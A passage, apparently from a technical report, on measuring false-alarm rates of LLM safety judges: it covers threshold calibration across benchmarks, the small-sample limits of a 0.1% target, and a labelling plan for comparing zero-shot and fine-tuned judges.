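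These recall figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each test set using that set's own labels, whereas a live filter needs a threshold in advance. When Weng and colleagues took thresholds that kept false alarms within 5% on one benchmark and applied them to another, the false-alarm rate rose to between 17% and 20%. Setting a threshold is presumably harder for a judge whose scores bunch near 1, since a small change can let through many more items.

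The 0.1% figures are also based on very few safe items. With the 1,680 prompts in OpenAI's moderation set, a limit of 0.1% allows at most one false alarm, so one unusual prompt can determine the result. A test set would need about 10,000 safe items to allow ten false alarms at that rate.

A team comparing a zero-shot judge with a fine-tuned one should therefore fix the limit first, then set each judge's threshold on the same sample of the team's own traffic. It should run both judges with and without reasoning, given how the order changed for Llama 3 8B. Only a small part of the sample needs labelling. In 10,000 random requests from the service above, about 100 would be harmful. For each judge, people would read down from the highest score until they had found ten harmless requests, which takes about 110 requests at most.
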